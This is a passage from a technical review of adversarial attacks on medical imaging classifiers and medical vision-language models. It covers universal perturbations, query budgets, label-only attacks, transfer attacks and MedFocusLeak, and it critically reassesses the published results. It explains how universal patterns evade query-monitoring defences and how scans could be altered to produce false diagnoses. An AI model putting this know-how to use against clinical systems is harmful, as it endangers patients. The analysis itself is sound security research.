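Under attack, all three chest networks labelled most images as pneumonia. Half the test images showed pneumonia, and the networks had already classified nearly all of those correctly, so their labels stayed the same. Only the labels of the healthy half could change, which limits the fooling rate to about 50%. In a clinic, this attack would cause many false alarms but hide few cases of pneumonia.

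Minimizing the summed confidence encourages this outcome. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.98 to the correct label of each of 100 healthy and 100 pneumonia images, for a total of 196. A pattern that makes every image look like pneumonia can lower the total to about 100. After that, most changes that make the pneumonia images look healthier also restore the correct label on the healthy ones, so they do little to lower the total further.

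Hirano and colleagues exceeded this ceiling on Inception v3, where their gradient-based attack changed 81.7% of chest labels with a pattern that made the network swap the two classes. On VGG16, their attack changed only 49.8%.

In the other tasks too, if a pattern pushes every image into one class, the fooling rate equals the share of images that were not already in that class. OCT has four equally common classes, so the limit is about 75%, and the attack on VGG16 reached it under the L-infinity norm. A fooling rate of 50% for chest X-rays or 75% for OCT can therefore mean that the classifier has become useless.

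An untargeted attacker also cannot choose which mistake the model will make. The skin perturbation for Inception v3 made the model classify many images as benign keratosis, a harmless growth, so cancers would be missed. The perturbation for ResNet50 made that model classify many images as melanoma.

### Where targeted attacks failed

For the targeted attacks, Koga and Takemoto chose one serious and one harmless class in each task. The success rates below include images that already belonged to the target class, so they mean little without the random controls in brackets.

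| Target class | Inception v3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 60.9% (10.4%) | 81.2% (10.6%) | 79.0% (7.7%) |
| Ordinary mole | 63.8% (64.8%) | 76.0% (66.6%) | 80.0% (72.4%) |
| Abnormal vessels under the retina | 92.2% (25.2%) | 93.5% (24.8%) | 97.9% (24.6%) |
| Normal retina | 27.3% (27.2%) | 28.6% (28.3%) | 25.1% (26.5%) |
| Pneumonia | 91.8% (45.9%) | 97.6% (42.4%) | 97.1% (48.5%) |
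| No pneumonia | 67.1% (54.4%) | 53.8% (57.6%) | 97.4% (51.5%) |

Attacks towards disease worked on every network, but those towards the harmless class did no better than a random pattern in five of nine cases, including all three for the retina. The most worrying exception for a hospital is VGG16 on chest X-rays, where one pattern made the network classify 97.4% of images as free of pneumonia.

Koga and Takemoto suggest that the search stalls when the target class is already common, because the summed confidence starts high and few changes improve it. That could explain the result for moles, which make up two-thirds of the skin images, but not the retinal failures, since normal retinas were only a quarter of that set. White-box attacks did well on the same targets, so these failures may come from the search method rather than resistance in the networks.

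### Up to ten million queries

Neither version of the paper gives a measured query total. The published version gives an upper limit of iterations times images, which is 5 million for the skin task. But the algorithm may test both signs of a wave in each iteration, and each test submits the whole set, so the maximum is twice as high:

2 signs × 5,000 iterations × 1,000 skin images = 10,000,000 queries

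The same calculation gives 8 million queries for the 800 OCT images and 2 million for the 200 chest X-rays. Recording the original labels adds one query per image. A skin run that lasts all 5,000 iterations takes at least 5 million queries, even if the first sign tried works every time. At the $1.50 per 1,000 images that Google charged in the SimBA test, 10 million queries would cost $15,000.

A smaller image set needs proportionally fewer queries. With 100 skin images, and so at most 1 million queries, the L2 pattern still changed the predicted labels of more than 50% of unseen images on Inception v3 and VGG16, and about 30% on ResNet50. With 500 images, it changed more than 60% on all three. The search overfits more easily to a small set, and the gap between the fooling rates on search images and unseen images narrowed as the set grew.

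An attacker also has to get the images. Koga and Takemoto took theirs from the same collections as the test images, which a real attacker might not have. However, the images may not need to be medical. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, found that existing algorithms can make universal perturbations for medical image classifiers from natural images. They attribute this to the common practice of starting from a network trained on everyday photographs.

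### When reuse pays off

Koga and Takemoto argue that the large number of queries "poses few problems" because the attacker can reuse the pattern. That depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter. The pattern takes fewer queries than separate attacks only when the number of images exceeds the number of queries spent on the pattern divided by the number a separate attack needs for each image.

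For the skin pattern and a full ZOO run of 384,000 queries, this gives 10,000,000 / 384,000, or about 26 images. Compared with an attack that needs only 170 queries, like the breast ultrasound attack in the next section, it gives about 59,000 images. A clinic that takes 100 scans a day would need 19 months to produce that many, and a software update in that time could make the pattern useless.

In the published version, Koga and Takemoto also compare their method with SimBA. They point out that attacking N images separately has the same upper limit on queries as building one pattern from N images, and that the pattern then works on further images without more queries. But SimBA usually needs fewer queries than the limit because it stops as soon as an image's label changes, which took 1,665 queries on average in the ImageNet test described earlier. At that rate, attacking 1,000 images separately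 would take about 1.7 million queries instead of 10 million, and the universal pattern would save queries only beyond about 6,000 images.

Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, found universal patterns using 40,000 queries, each with a different photograph. They searched over only 27 values, which formed a tile repeated across the image. With an L-infinity bound of 0.05, the patterns fooled four ImageNet networks on 61–72% of unseen images, but fooled Inception v3 on only 22%. Making the networks predict one chosen class took 4 million queries and succeeded on about half of the images.

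The table shows the break-even points for three of these patterns.

| Separate attack | Queries per image | Skin pattern, 10 million | Chest pattern, 2 million | *You Only Query Once*, 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, full run | 384,000 | 26 images | 5 images | less than 1 image |
| SimBA, untargeted mean | 1,665 | 6,000 images | 1,200 images | 24 images |
| Breast ultrasound attack | 170 | 59,000 images | 12,000 images | 240 images |

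These figures are only illustrative, because they combine different tasks, networks and size limits. They also ignore failed attacks. Allowing for ZOO's 88.9% success rate and the skin pattern's 78.8% raises the first figure from 26 images to 29.

### No queries for the final image

A universal pattern also means the attacker does not need to query the model with the patient's image, regardless of the break-even point. The attacker can build the pattern before the patient arrives, perhaps through another account or another hospital's copy of the same product, and add it to the scan on its way to the classifier. The model then processes the altered image once, as part of normal care.

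Ali, Azad and colleagues write in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that monitoring defences, which compare queries, are designed to detect an attack while the attacker is still building it, not to stop attacks that send no queries. A monitor could detect Koga and Takemoto's search, which submits each image up to 10,000 times with slightly different patterns, but it would have nothing to compare when the finished pattern arrives on a new patient's scan.

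On Inception v3, the skin pattern leaves about one label in five unchanged, and an attacker who cannot query the altered image will not know in advance which ones. The study added the pattern to images already resized to 299×299 pixels. It did not test the effect of cropping, though clinical software may crop each scan differently, which would shift the pattern relative to the anatomy.

Training a model to withstand such patterns has had little success. Hirano and colleagues made ten universal patterns for a network, added them to half of its training images, retrained it, and attacked it with a new pattern. After five rounds, robustness had improved in very few cases.

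### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use gradient-free methods to search for universal patterns. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm. After 64 generations, its pattern cut the accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9%. The pattern did less damage to a vision transformer, a newer type of network, whose accuracy fell from 81.1% to 58.2%. Each generation tests many patterns on a batch of images, so the attack takes far more than 64 queries.

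In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (June 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues designed an attack without querying the target models. They used the gradients of a different pathology model, UNI2-h, to make a pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 20 grey levels, then added it to images of colorectal tissue. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5% on one target model, Virchow2, and from 96.4% to 48.7% on another, Prov-Gigapath.

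The same study compared a universal pattern with patterns made separately for individual image patches. The separate patterns cut UNI2-h's accuracy from 97.4% to zero on the patches they were made for, but left it at 95.0% on new patches. The universal pattern cut accuracy to 14.1% on the images used to make it and 12.3% on new images.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that supposedly black-box attacks of this kind often rely on the target's training data or on knowing its number of classes. The pathology pattern partly avoids this problem, because it also lowered accuracy by 16 to 52 percentage points on a tumour collection not used to make it. But its makers had full access to a model built for the same kind of image, and someone attacking a proprietary hospital product may not have such access.

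## Breast ultrasound classifiers that return only a label

Most of the attacks so far rely on changes in the model's output probabilities, so hiding these looks like a simple defence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, point to medical imaging software and commercial services that already withhold confidence scores because of privacy rules or limited resources on mobile devices. Anyone attacking such a system has to use a label-only attack.

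In 2018, the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues took a median of 2.7 million queries. By 2024, a different kind of search could change the label of almost every breast ultrasound image in one study, with a median of 170 queries against one of the networks.

### A distance in place of a score

Most slightly altered copies of a scan keep its label, so the attacker cannot tell which alterations helped. The attacker can instead fix a pattern of change and measure how strong it must be to flip the label. That strength is a continuous quantity, even though each query returns only a label.

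Let x₀ be the original image and θ the pattern, or direction. The attacker wants

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x₀ + λ · θ/‖θ‖ gets a different label

This is the distance to the decision boundary along θ, and a binary search finds it. Suppose the label has flipped to benign at a distance of 8. The attacker tries 4 (benign), 2 (malignant), 3 (benign) and 2.5 (malignant), and knows that the boundary lies between 2.5 and 3. Every query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it about a thousandfold. The method assumes that the label changes only once along the line. If it changes more than once, the attacker first has to scan the line in small steps.

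The attack then becomes a search for the direction with the shortest distance. It succeeds once that distance falls within the perturbation bound.

A targeted attack needs a starting point that already has the desired label, so *GuidedRay* (2026), a label-only method, gives the attacker at least one image that the model assigns to the target class.

### Sign-OPT estimates a slope

An early attack of this kind, OPT, estimated the slope of g by comparing its values in two nearby directions. Each value takes its own binary search, and a single image could take 20,000 queries. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gets the sign of the slope from one query.

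Suppose the boundary lies at a distance of 6 along the current direction. The attacker tilts the direction slightly by adding a faint random pattern, then queries the image at the same distance along the new direction. If the label changes, the boundary is closer in the new direction; otherwise, it is further away.

Sign-OPT does this for 200 random patterns, adds up those that brought the boundary closer and subtracts the rest. It uses the result to adjust the direction, then runs a new binary search. By the square-root rule given earlier, an estimate from 200 patterns in a space of 150,528 values typically has a cosine of 0.036 with the true gradient, and keeping only the signs lowers it to about 0.029. A budget of 10,000 queries allows fewer than 50 such steps.

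The method improves slowly. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average L2 norm of the change was 23.19 after 4,000 queries, 2.99 after 30,000 and 1.21 after 160,000, which is lower than the 1.51 average for a white-box attack.

### RayS flips blocks of pixels

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) does not estimate gradients. It searches only perturbations in which each pixel value goes up or down by the same amount. These suit an L-infinity bound because they use the full allowance at every pixel, and strong white-box attacks mostly produce such perturbations too.

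RayS starts by brightening the whole image evenly. It then flips the sign of the entire pattern, then of each half, then of each quarter, and so on. After each flip, it makes one query at the shortest distance found so far. If the original label comes back, the flip cannot have shortened the distance, and RayS drops it after that single query. Otherwise, RayS finds the new distance by binary search and keeps the flip if the distance is shorter.

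The checks alone take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255 queries by the end of the 128-block stage, so an attack that succeeds within 250 queries has never used finer blocks. In a 224×224 colour image, each of these blocks contains 1,176 values, or about five rows of one colour channel. RayS saves queries by starting with coarse patterns, much as ZOO does with its small noise image. Liu and colleagues prove that the flipping also moves the pattern towards the signs of the gradient, provided the errors in choosing blocks stay small.

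Comparing RayS, which uses only the label, with Square Attack, which uses the scores, gives a rough estimate of how many more queries an attack needs when the scores are hidden. On Inception v3 with an L-infinity bound of 0.05, Square Attack averaged 197 queries with a median of 24. RayS averaged 748 with a median of 370, and it succeeded on 98.9% of images. Hiding the scores therefore multiplied the median by about 15 and the average by about four, but it protected very few images. These ratios are approximate because the two papers used different samples of photographs.

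### The breast ultrasound study

In *Semantic-Aware Adaptive Binary Search for Hard-Label Black-Box Attack*, Yiqing Ma, Lucke and colleagues (2024) combined four public collections into a set of 3,378 breast ultrasound images, 1,698 benign and 1,680 malignant. They used 700 for testing and the rest to retrain five ImageNet networks, which classified between 81% and 88% of the test images correctly. The attacks had an L-infinity bound of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries.

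They made two changes to RayS. The first is to the tolerance, the width at which a binary search stops. RayS always uses a tolerance of 0.001. The new version starts at 0.1 and tightens the tolerance as the distance approaches the bound, so it wastes fewer queries on directions that are still far from succeeding.

The second change is an anatomical mask. A separate segmentation network marks the tumour and the mammary tissue. Once the blocks become small, the attack skips any blocks outside the mask that are near the top or bottom of the image. Making the mask requires no queries to the target model, but the attacker needs a segmentation network trained on breast ultrasound.

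The table shows the results on ResNet50. The averages and medians cover successful attacks only.

| Search | Mean queries | Median queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS, tolerance 0.001 | 412 | 248.5 | 99.83% |
| RayS, tolerance 0.01 | 346 | 206 | 99.83% |
| RayS, tolerance 0.1 | 299 | 159 | 99.15% |
| RayS with mask | 396 | 238 | 99.83% |
| Adaptive tolerance | 323 | 175.5 | 99.83% |
| Adaptive tolerance with mask | 313 | 169.5 | 99.83% |

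Nearly all of the saving comes from the tolerance. Adding the mask to the adaptive search lowers the median by only six queries, so an attacker without a segmentation network loses little. Fixing the tolerance at 0.1 takes even fewer queries, but about four more attacks fail. ResNet50 classified about 581 test images correctly, so a success rate of 99.83% means one attack failed.

These tolerances are finer than they look, because Chen and Gu's algorithm measures distance by the L2 norm. Moving every value of a 224×224 colour image by 1, the full range, gives a norm of 388, so a tolerance of 0.1 is about 0.07 of a grey level per value, and 0.001 is less than a thousandth of a level. (The ultrasound paper gives the tolerance as an L-infinity distance. If that were right, a search with a tolerance of 0.1 could never have found a change within the bound of 0.05, yet it succeeded on more than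 99% of images.) An attacker who has to submit 8-bit files gains nothing from such precision. Searching 255 whole grey levels takes only eight queries, whereas a first search down to 0.001 takes 19. A search in whole levels might fail on a few more images, because it could not detect small improvements.

Yiqing Ma and colleagues chose their settings on ResNet50, but the new version also needed fewer queries than RayS on the other four networks. Its medians there were between 177 and 261 queries, compared with 256.5 to 384 for RayS. DenseNet121, the most accurate of the five, took the most queries, with a mean of 509.

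The mean (313 queries) is nearly twice the median (170) because some images are much harder to attack than others. On ResNet50, the new version needed more than 400 queries on 15.7% of images and more than 600 on 9.6%, so an attacker limited to 400 queries per image would succeed on roughly 84% of them. Using the mean instead of the median lowers the break-even point for the universal skin pattern in the previous section from 59,000 images to about 32,000.

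### Twelve grey levels

The bound of 0.05 equals 12.75 grey levels, so a pixel in an 8-bit file can change by at most 12. RayS changes almost every pixel by nearly the full amount, so the brightness can jump by up to 24 levels where neighbouring blocks change in opposite directions. Much of an ultrasound picture is dark, and 12 levels is 30% of the brightness of a pixel at level 40.

Yiqing Ma and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but their evidence is a formula, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For brightness between 0 and 1, it is

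PSNR = −20 · log₁₀(root-mean-square change)

The new attack averaged 27.9 decibels on ResNet50, or a typical change of about 10 grey levels per value. The formula does not measure whether a radiologist would notice faint bands across a scan.

Two features of the experiment may also favour the attacker. Most of the scans are rectangular, and the researchers padded them with black to make them square before the attack. If clinical software adds the padding itself, an attacker who submits the original scan cannot alter the padding. RayS also treats the three colour channels as separate values, so it can add a coloured tint that a greyscale file cannot store.

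### A contest under one norm

The study also ran OPT and Sign-OPT on ResNet50. The last column of the table is a recalculation that counts each failed attack as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Mean queries, successes only | Success | PSNR | Mean queries, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 3,218 | 33.72% | 41.5 dB | 7,713 |
| Sign-OPT | 7,066 | 24.78% | 42.6 dB | 9,273 |
| RayS | 412 | 99.83% | 27.9 dB | 428 |
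| Adaptive tolerance with mask | 313 | 99.83% | 27.9 dB | 330 |

The gap is real for an attacker who cares only about the L-infinity bound, and counting the failures widens it. It does not show that Sign-OPT is a poor attack in general, because Sign-OPT minimises the L2 norm. A change with a small L2 norm still counts as a failure if one pixel moves by more than 0.05. Chen and Gu found a similar gap on ImageNet and cite the difference in norms to explain why their result does not conflict with the original paper.

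The 10,000-query limit probably also caused some of Sign-OPT's failures. Its successful attacks used a median of 7,137 queries, and on ImageNet it made most of its progress between 4,000 and 30,000 queries.

Sign-OPT has the better PSNR, and its typical change of 1.9 grey levels is less than a fifth of RayS's. Part of that advantage comes from the bound of 0.05 on the largest change. If Sign-OPT's changes are spread like random noise, the largest of the 150,528 values will be about 4.5 times the root-mean-square change. The root-mean-square change then has to stay below about 0.011 to meet the bound, which means a PSNR above 39 decibels. Only images that need very little change can meet that condition, so if the PSNR average covers only successes, it describes the easiest quarter of the images.

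A tighter limit on the overall change makes label-only attacks much harder. Liu and colleagues tested their own attack, DPAttack, on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 1,000 queries per image. It succeeded on up to 97.5% of images under an L-infinity bound of 0.05, but on only 44.5% under an L2 bound of 5, which allows about a quarter as much overall change. Query counts in the low hundreds therefore depend on a bound that lets every pixel move by 12 levels. If a clinician or an automatic check would reject such an image, the attacker needs a smaller change and many more queries.

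### Are medical images easier to attack?

Researchers disagree about whether medical image classifiers are easier to attack. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson and Kohane (2018) argued that medicine may be uniquely susceptible, partly for technical reasons and partly because healthcare payments give people a motive for fraud. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Xingjun Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) then measured how much an attack must change an image. Yiqing Ma and colleagues, by contrast, write that black-box attacks are harder on medical images because they take more queries.

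Xingjun Ma and colleagues ran white-box attacks on networks that classify retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. The three iterative attacks cut accuracy from 88–94% to below 0.5% while changing each pixel by at most one grey level. They cite work in which attacks on natural images often needed changes of more than eight levels.

That comparison is uneven because the figure of eight levels comes from targeted attacks, while the medical attacks were untargeted. Untargeted attacks on natural images need much smaller perturbations. In the ZOO experiments, the white-box attack changed ImageNet labels with perturbations whose L2 norm averaged 0.37, or about 0.2 of a grey level per value. That figure is an average over images, whereas the medical figure is the bound at which almost every attack works, but there is little evidence here of an eightfold difference.

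Their explanation is that medical images have rich textures, which create large sensitive areas, and mainly that networks built for ImageNet are too complex for simple medical tasks. An oversized network can learn a very steep loss, so that a small change to the image has a large effect. But they also found that on chest X-rays, with a bound of 0.3 of a level, a single-step attack reduced accuracy to 16% with two classes, 10% with three and 3% with four. If more classes make an attack easier, a two-class medical task should be harder to attack than ImageNet with its 1,000.

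The chest X-ray network was also weak before any attack, with an accuracy of 94% but an area under the curve (AUC) of only 61%. The AUC is the chance that a random diseased image scores higher than a random healthy one, so guessing would give 50%. Results from a network that has barely learned to recognise the disease are weak evidence about a working clinical product.

Chen and Gu attacked two of the same network types on ImageNet with the same bound and cap, so the query counts can be checked more directly. The table compares the original RayS on ultrasound and ImageNet images.

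| Network | Images | Mean queries | Median queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 574 | 296 | 99.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Breast ultrasound | 412 | 248.5 | 99.83% |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | 748 | 370 | 98.9% |
| Inception v3 | Breast ultrasound | 484 | 296 | 99.83% |

Attacks on the ultrasound images took 16–35% fewer queries than attacks on ImageNet images, which contradicts the claim by Yiqing Ma and colleagues that medical images need more. They illustrate the claim with five images on which RayS was exceptionally slow, but the ImageNet averages imply a long tail of slow attacks on ImageNet too.

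This does not establish that medical images are easier to attack in general. The ultrasound networks had two classes and learned from fewer than 2,700 images, and either could have changed the result. A fair test would train the same network on medical and natural images with equal numbers of classes and training examples. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still cites Xingjun Ma's older study as demonstrating that medical images need smaller changes.

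Attacks may be easier to detect on medical images. Xingjun Ma and colleagues trained detectors on the network's internal features, and one type reached an AUC above 98% against every attack they tried. However, those attacks were not designed to avoid detection.

### Attacks limited to 50 queries

DPAttack, the 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues, belongs to the same family as RayS but starts from a better pattern. It builds this pattern from the strength of each frequency in the image, which takes no queries, rather than brightening the whole image. When it flips signs, it keeps neighbouring pixels with the same sign together, whereas RayS cuts the image into equal blocks regardless of the pattern.

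The better start helps most when the attacker has few queries. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, one version of DPAttack succeeded on 37% of images within ten queries, compared with 2% for RayS. The other version, allowed up to 3,000 queries, succeeded on every image, using a mean of 180 and a median of 39. The 2024 breast ultrasound figures may therefore overstate how many queries a label-only attacker needs today, although DPAttack has not been tried on those scans.

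Its medical test used PathMNIST, a dataset of 28×28-pixel images of colorectal tissue. The target was a simple network without the convolutional filters of the other models. The table gives the share of 200 images whose label changed within 50 queries. ADBA, an earlier improvement on RayS, compares two flips at a time. One version of DPAttack uses a fixed block size for its frequency analysis, and another chooses the size for each image.

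| Images | Network | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed | DPAttack, chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, 28×28 | simple network | 21.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | VGG-16 | 13.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | ResNet-18 | 10.0% | 36.0% | 31.0% |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | ViT-B-32 | 17.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Successful attacks on PathMNIST averaged 37 queries for ADBA and 31 and 35 for the two versions of DPAttack. The tissue images look resistant compared with the ResNet-50 results, but they are about as easy to attack as CIFAR-10 photographs of similar size with DPAttack, and easier with ADBA. The two ImageNet rows differ by more than 20 percentage points under DPAttack, so the choice of network can matter more than whether the images are medical.

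DPAttack also worked on four commercial image-labelling services, using only the top label. With a bound of 0.05, the version that chooses its block size changed the label of 75% to 100% of the test photographs, depending on the service, and its successful attacks averaged about 20 queries. DPAttack was less effective against an ImageNet network trained on adversarial images, where it succeeded on only about half of the images within 1,000 queries, compared with more than 95% on the ordinary ResNet-50.

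## Medical vision-language models attacked with and without queries

The classifiers in the earlier sections choose from a fixed list of diagnoses. A vision-language model writes a reply to an image and a written question, so it has no list of class scores for an attacker to raise or lower unless the question is multiple-choice.

### When the answer is a letter

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a single letter. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. If a question has options A to E and the model is told to reply with only the letter, the first token of its reply is its answer. A score-based attack can then use the probabilities of the five letters directly as class probabilities.

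Suppose the correct answer, B, has a probability of 0.48 and the next most likely answer, D, has 0.30. The attacker has to close a gap of log 0.48 − log 0.30 = 0.47. As in ZOO's loss, this difference in log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so the logits of the thousands of other tokens do not affect it.

If the interface returns only the answer letter, the attacker needs a label-only attack, unless the model samples the letter from its probabilities. In that case, the attacker can ask the same question 100 times and estimate the probability of answer B to within about five percentage points, but each such estimate takes 100 queries.

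An attacker who alters a scan in advance may not know how the clinician will word the question. *SPARTA* (Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) optimises the image change against an adjustable text prompt so that it works with many wordings. Across three medical models, the attack succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the baseline.

### The MedGemma study

*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, a 2026 study hosted by the machine-learning conference ICML, runs a zeroth-order attack on next-token scores and restricts the search to low-frequency patterns. The targets are Google's medical models MedGemma 4B and 27B and a general model, Qwen3-VL 4B (4B means 4 billion weights). The questions come from MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical exam questions. The attack changed more than 40% of the answers the models had initially got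 right, on images that included radiology, pathology and electrocardiograms.

The attack did worse when it could change only brightness, which the study attributes to having fewer degrees of freedom. By a rough calculation, if the score's slopes for red, green and blue at each pixel are unrelated, a grey change can move the score only 1/√3, or 58%, as far as a colour change under the same L-infinity bound. If the three slopes agree, it can move the score just as far. A greyscale radiograph file allows only brightness changes, so the weaker result is the relevant one for X-rays.

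The abstract does not give the perturbation bounds, the number of images or the queries per image. The 40% therefore shows that the attack is possible but not how many queries it needs, so readers can't compare it with the 170 queries of the breast ultrasound attack.

A forum post, *Fine-tune our first 2B medical VLM on a single MacBook M4*, reports that MedGemma 4B scored 18.8% on the image questions in MedXpertQA, where guessing among the five options would score 20%. If that score is right, many of the smaller model's "initially correct" answers may be lucky guesses, with the top two answer letters scored almost equally. A change that only reshuffled such guesses would flip four out of five of them. A control with random noise of the same size would help separate these flips from those caused by the attack, but the abstract doesn't mention one.

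MedGemma's weights are public, so an attacker could compute its gradient directly. The experiment simulates an attack on a product whose maker keeps the weights private. If the maker built that product on MedGemma, the attacker could use the public version as a surrogate and might not need to query the product at all.

### What makes an attack transfer

An attack transfers when an image built to fool a surrogate model also fools the target. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) measured what affects transfer between medical classifiers. They used two network types, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, and three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 findings on chest X-rays, and cancer in lymph node tissue. Their attacker could not query the target. They limited changes to about 2.5 grey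 levels, chosen as the largest change that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image.

The table shows the target's AUC, averaged over two gradient attacks and both network types. At an AUC of 0, every diseased image scores below every healthy one. "Pretrained" means the network was first trained on ImageNet photographs.

| Surrogate and target | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
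| No attack, target pretrained | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target not pretrained | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same type, both pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same type, neither pretrained | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different types, both pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different types, neither pretrained | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different types, only target pretrained | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

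On retinal photographs, sharing the target's pretraining helped the attack more than sharing its network type. Attacks from a pretrained surrogate of a different network type cut the pretrained target's AUC to 0.24, while attacks from such a surrogate without pretraining left it at 0.86. The effect was smaller for chest X-rays and reversed for lymph node tissue. ImageNet pretraining helped the attacker most where it improved the classifier most.

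The attack also depended on the training data. Bortsova and colleagues split each collection in half by patient and trained the target on one half and the surrogate on the other. With the same network type, this made the attack much weaker in all three tasks, even though both halves came from the same source. Halving the surrogate's share again weakened the attack further for retinas and chest X-rays. According to Bortsova and colleagues, earlier medical studies of such attacks had all trained the surrogate on exactly the target's data, so their results probably overstate how well the attacks would work against a product trained on private scans.

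They advise developers not to publish design details or rely only on standard pretrained networks and public datasets. This advice is harder to follow with vision-language models, because few hospitals could train one from scratch.

### How MedFocusLeak works

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, applied transfer to medical vision-language models with an attack called MedFocusLeak. Their surrogates are four versions of CLIP, a family of public networks that learn to match pictures with captions. The attacker's aim is a false but believable report, and the attack builds it in four stages:

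1. A language model makes a few small edits to the true findings, such as "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate".
2. The attack writes the false text on a blank white image, then alters image and text in turn to produce a target for the surrogates to match.
3. A segmentation network marks the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis. The attack picks the ten largest square patches outside it and changes only those, by at most 16 grey levels, so that random crops of the scan resemble the target in the surrogates' internal features.
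4. An extra term in the loss draws the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image, away from the diagnostic region and towards the altered background.

The extra term is log(attention on the diagnostic region) − log(attention on the background). If the two attention shares are 0.7 and 0.3, the term equals 0.85, and if the attack shifts them to 0.4 and 0.6, it falls to −0.41. Leaving the term out lowered the attack's score on one open model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, from 0.74 to 0.55.

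The attack leaves the tissue of interest unchanged, so a radiologist should still reach the right diagnosis, unlike in the fatty liver attack, which altered some of the evidence. It suits scans with wide margins, and Ghosh and colleagues expect it to work less well on pathology slides, where tissue fills most of the frame.

They claim theirs is the first systematic study of transferable attacks on medical vision-language models, though *Medusa* (2025) had already presented such an attack against medical systems that retrieve documents to help them answer.

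### What its scores measure

The main measure, MTR, is a score between 0 and 1. A language model compares the replies to the original and altered scans and gives a high score if an important diagnostic detail has changed but the type of scan has not. The table shows the averages over 1,000 medical images, next to the best of five earlier transfer attacks.

| Target | MedFocusLeak | Best earlier attack |
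|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B, open | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, open | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision, medical | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5, commercial | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| MedVLM-R1, medical | 0.40 | 0.35 |

An MTR of 0.48 is an average score, not a 48% success rate. The judge's instructions describe a score of 0.4 to 0.6 as a partial or ambiguous attack, so an average of 0.48 could come from a few severe errors or from many vague ones.

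The score may also be well above zero even without an attack. AttackVLM, one of the five earlier attacks, scored 0.28 on chest X-rays with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AttackVLM succeeded on only 2% of chest X-rays with Gemini 2.5. Zhao and colleagues define success differently, requiring the reply to match a chosen picture. Still, a model's replies to two nearly identical scans can differ in some clinical detail without any attack, and the judge would give credit for that difference. MedFocusLeak's own results are consistent with this, since its score on Gemini rose only from 0.33 to 0.34 when the bound doubled from 4 to 8 grey levels. Ghosh and colleagues report no results for harmless random noise, which the comparison needs as a baseline.

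They also multiply MTR by a measure of image similarity to get a combined score. (The paper describes a geometric mean, but the main table contains plain products.) According to the text, the combined score of 0.408 on GPT-5 is nearly double the 0.225 of the strongest earlier attack. However, the table lists 0.33 for AttackVLM, which makes the improvement about 21%.

In a second test, on 100 chest X-rays, BioMedLlama-Vision gave a wrong class more than 90% of the time under the attack. Success was defined as any incorrect class, so the figure may include images that the model would have misclassified without the attack.

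For the human evaluation, three medical interns supervised by a senior doctor rated 30 altered images per scan type on scales from 1 to 5.

| Rating | MedFocusLeak | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done by the changed text | 3.94 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Image quality | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Overall success | 3.75 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

On the quality scale, 5 means the altered image looks identical to the original, and 3 means the changes are noticeable but the scan is still readable. A rating of 3.5 is better than the rivals achieved, but it does not support the paper's claim that the changes are imperceptible. Bortsova and colleagues could see a change of 2.5 grey levels on chest X-rays, and the bound here is six times as large.

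### Newer commercial models

Zhao and colleagues tested models released after GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with M-Attack-V2, which also uses four CLIP surrogates. The attacker picks an everyday photograph as the target and alters the original image until the surrogates' features for the two images match.

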